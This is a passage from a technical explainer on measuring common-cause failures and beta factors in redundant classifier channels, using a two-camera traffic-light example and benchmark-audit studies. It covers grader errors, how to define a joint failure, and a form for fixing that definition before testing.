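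However, agreement between models doesn't prove that the reference answer is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same and differed from the reference. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling. So the unanimous answers could be shared mistakes, and the researchers treat the 134 questions only as candidates for human review.

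### Mistakes by the scoring software

The software that compares outputs with the reference can create or hide joint failures. An earlier version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program copied reference answers into some of the models' answers and found only 12 of the 134 conflicts.

Chen had a similar problem when measuring how often all the models fail together. An early grader took the first letter it found in a response as the answer, so it misread models that wrote long explanations. Measured accuracy was off by 26 percentage points for one of them, Llama-4-Maverick, and by 5 points on average across the models. Chen had kept the responses and could regrade them all without rerunning the models.

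Chen kept only programming problems where the grader accepted a known correct solution. He also allowed three times the official time limit so that correct but slow programs would not count as failures. A tester of traffic-light classifiers can do something similar by running the reference labels through the scoring software as if they came from a channel, which should produce a score of 100%. If both networks write "yellow" but the software requires "amber", it will score every amber light as the same wrong label from both networks, and this test would reveal the mismatch.

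Some grading decisions have no single right setting. In Chen's test without answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 science questions when a majority of the five judging models decided whether an answer was right. For the same answers, the number fell to 3 (3.8%) if one favourable judge was enough and rose to 19 (24.1%) if all five had to agree that an answer was right.

Traffic lights have doubtful cases too, such as a light that changes while the channel is processing the image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) records doubt as a distribution over labels. One object has a weight of 0.76 for "person", 0.05 for "rider" and 0.20 for "can't solve". A tester could exclude such cases or accept more than one label, but has to choose before seeing which option favours the channels.

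### A form to fill in before testing

The same applies to the definition of joint failure as a whole. Anyone who picks a definition after the test can choose between 0.13 and 0.51 for the pair of channels in the log. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* calls thorough documentation of the independence analysis and the statistical model critical when channels have separate validation targets. Six entries are enough to fix the event. For the 1oo2 car, they could read as follows:

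| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The channels, the rule that combines them and the fallback | Two cameras; the car stops if either calls for it |
| Output mapping | What the adjudicator compares, and what a missing output means | Red and amber mean stop, green and none mean drive on; a missing output means stop |
| Harm rule | The combinations of true situation and outputs that count | Both channels call for driving on at a stop signal |
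| Unit and window | What counts as one demand, and when an output is too late | One approach to a junction; the last label before braking must begin |
| Reference answer | Its source, how to check it and how to treat doubtful cases | Signal controller's record; review of all joint errors and 1,000 random agreements; exclude lights that change within the last half second |
| Denominator | The demands included, and whose failures a shared fraction uses | Encounters that require a stop; the average of both channels' misses |

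This definition gives 18 joint misses in the log's 2,500 encounters and a shared fraction of 0.51. To score the comparator, the tester would change the architecture, keep the four labels separate in the output mapping, and amend the harm rule to require that both channels give the same label. This would give 11 misses and a shared fraction of 0.31.

The form should also list any simplification. Tunctürk and colleagues' voter decides on each hazard code separately, so two agents that leave out different codes don't cause it to fail. They still count any two failed agents as a system failure, which they call a conservative approximation. Readers who know this can tell in which direction the result is likely to be wrong.

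### Signs that a beta factor describes another event

A quoted beta factor often has none of these entries. A value that describes hardware, as those in the annex to IEC 61508 do, is one warning sign. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of nuclear control systems, gives the same group of processors a beta of 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. A designer who used the hardware value for software would understate the fraction of failures that are shared by a factor of more than four.

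The source of a number also helps identify which definition applies. An IEC 61508 checklist score is based on the checklist answers, not on a comparison of the channels' outputs on the same demands. If a supplier retrained both networks on the same faulty labels, they could make many more joint errors while the checklist answers stayed the same.

The wording may not specify whether the wrong outputs have to match. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) separates common cause failures, in which one or more events make several channels fail concurrently, from common mode failures, in which the channels fail in the same way and give the same erroneous result. For classifiers, this is close to the difference between simultaneous errors and identical wrong outputs, which have shared fractions of 0.34 and 0.13 in the log. But Govardhan Rao and co-authors, in explaining the checklist,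 describe beta as the fraction of failures that are common mode. Other sources define it through common causes, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which event the number describes.

A missing time window also causes problems. Rausand and Lundteigen collect several definitions, including one from the nuclear industry that requires the faults to exist simultaneously or within a short interval, and one from NASA that includes any failures with a shared cause during the same mission. Two cameras that fail a week apart because of the same faulty seal could count under NASA's definition but not under the nuclear one. Neither definition fits two cameras that misread the same light and work normally a second later.

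Using one beta for both missed stops and false calls to stop is also suspect. In the log, the channels average 35 missed stops each and share 18 of them, a ratio of 0.51, but they average 125 false calls each and share only 40, a ratio of 0.32.

Finally, readers should ask where a beta between 1% and 10% came from. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives this as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment and treats 50% as a stress scenario. A tester can check a quoted beta by using it to predict the number of joint misses. Counting both common causes and chance, the log should contain about 2 joint misses if beta is 5% and about 4 if it is 10%. It contains 18, so unless most of those turn out to be errors in the reference answers, neither value describes how these two channels miss stop signals.
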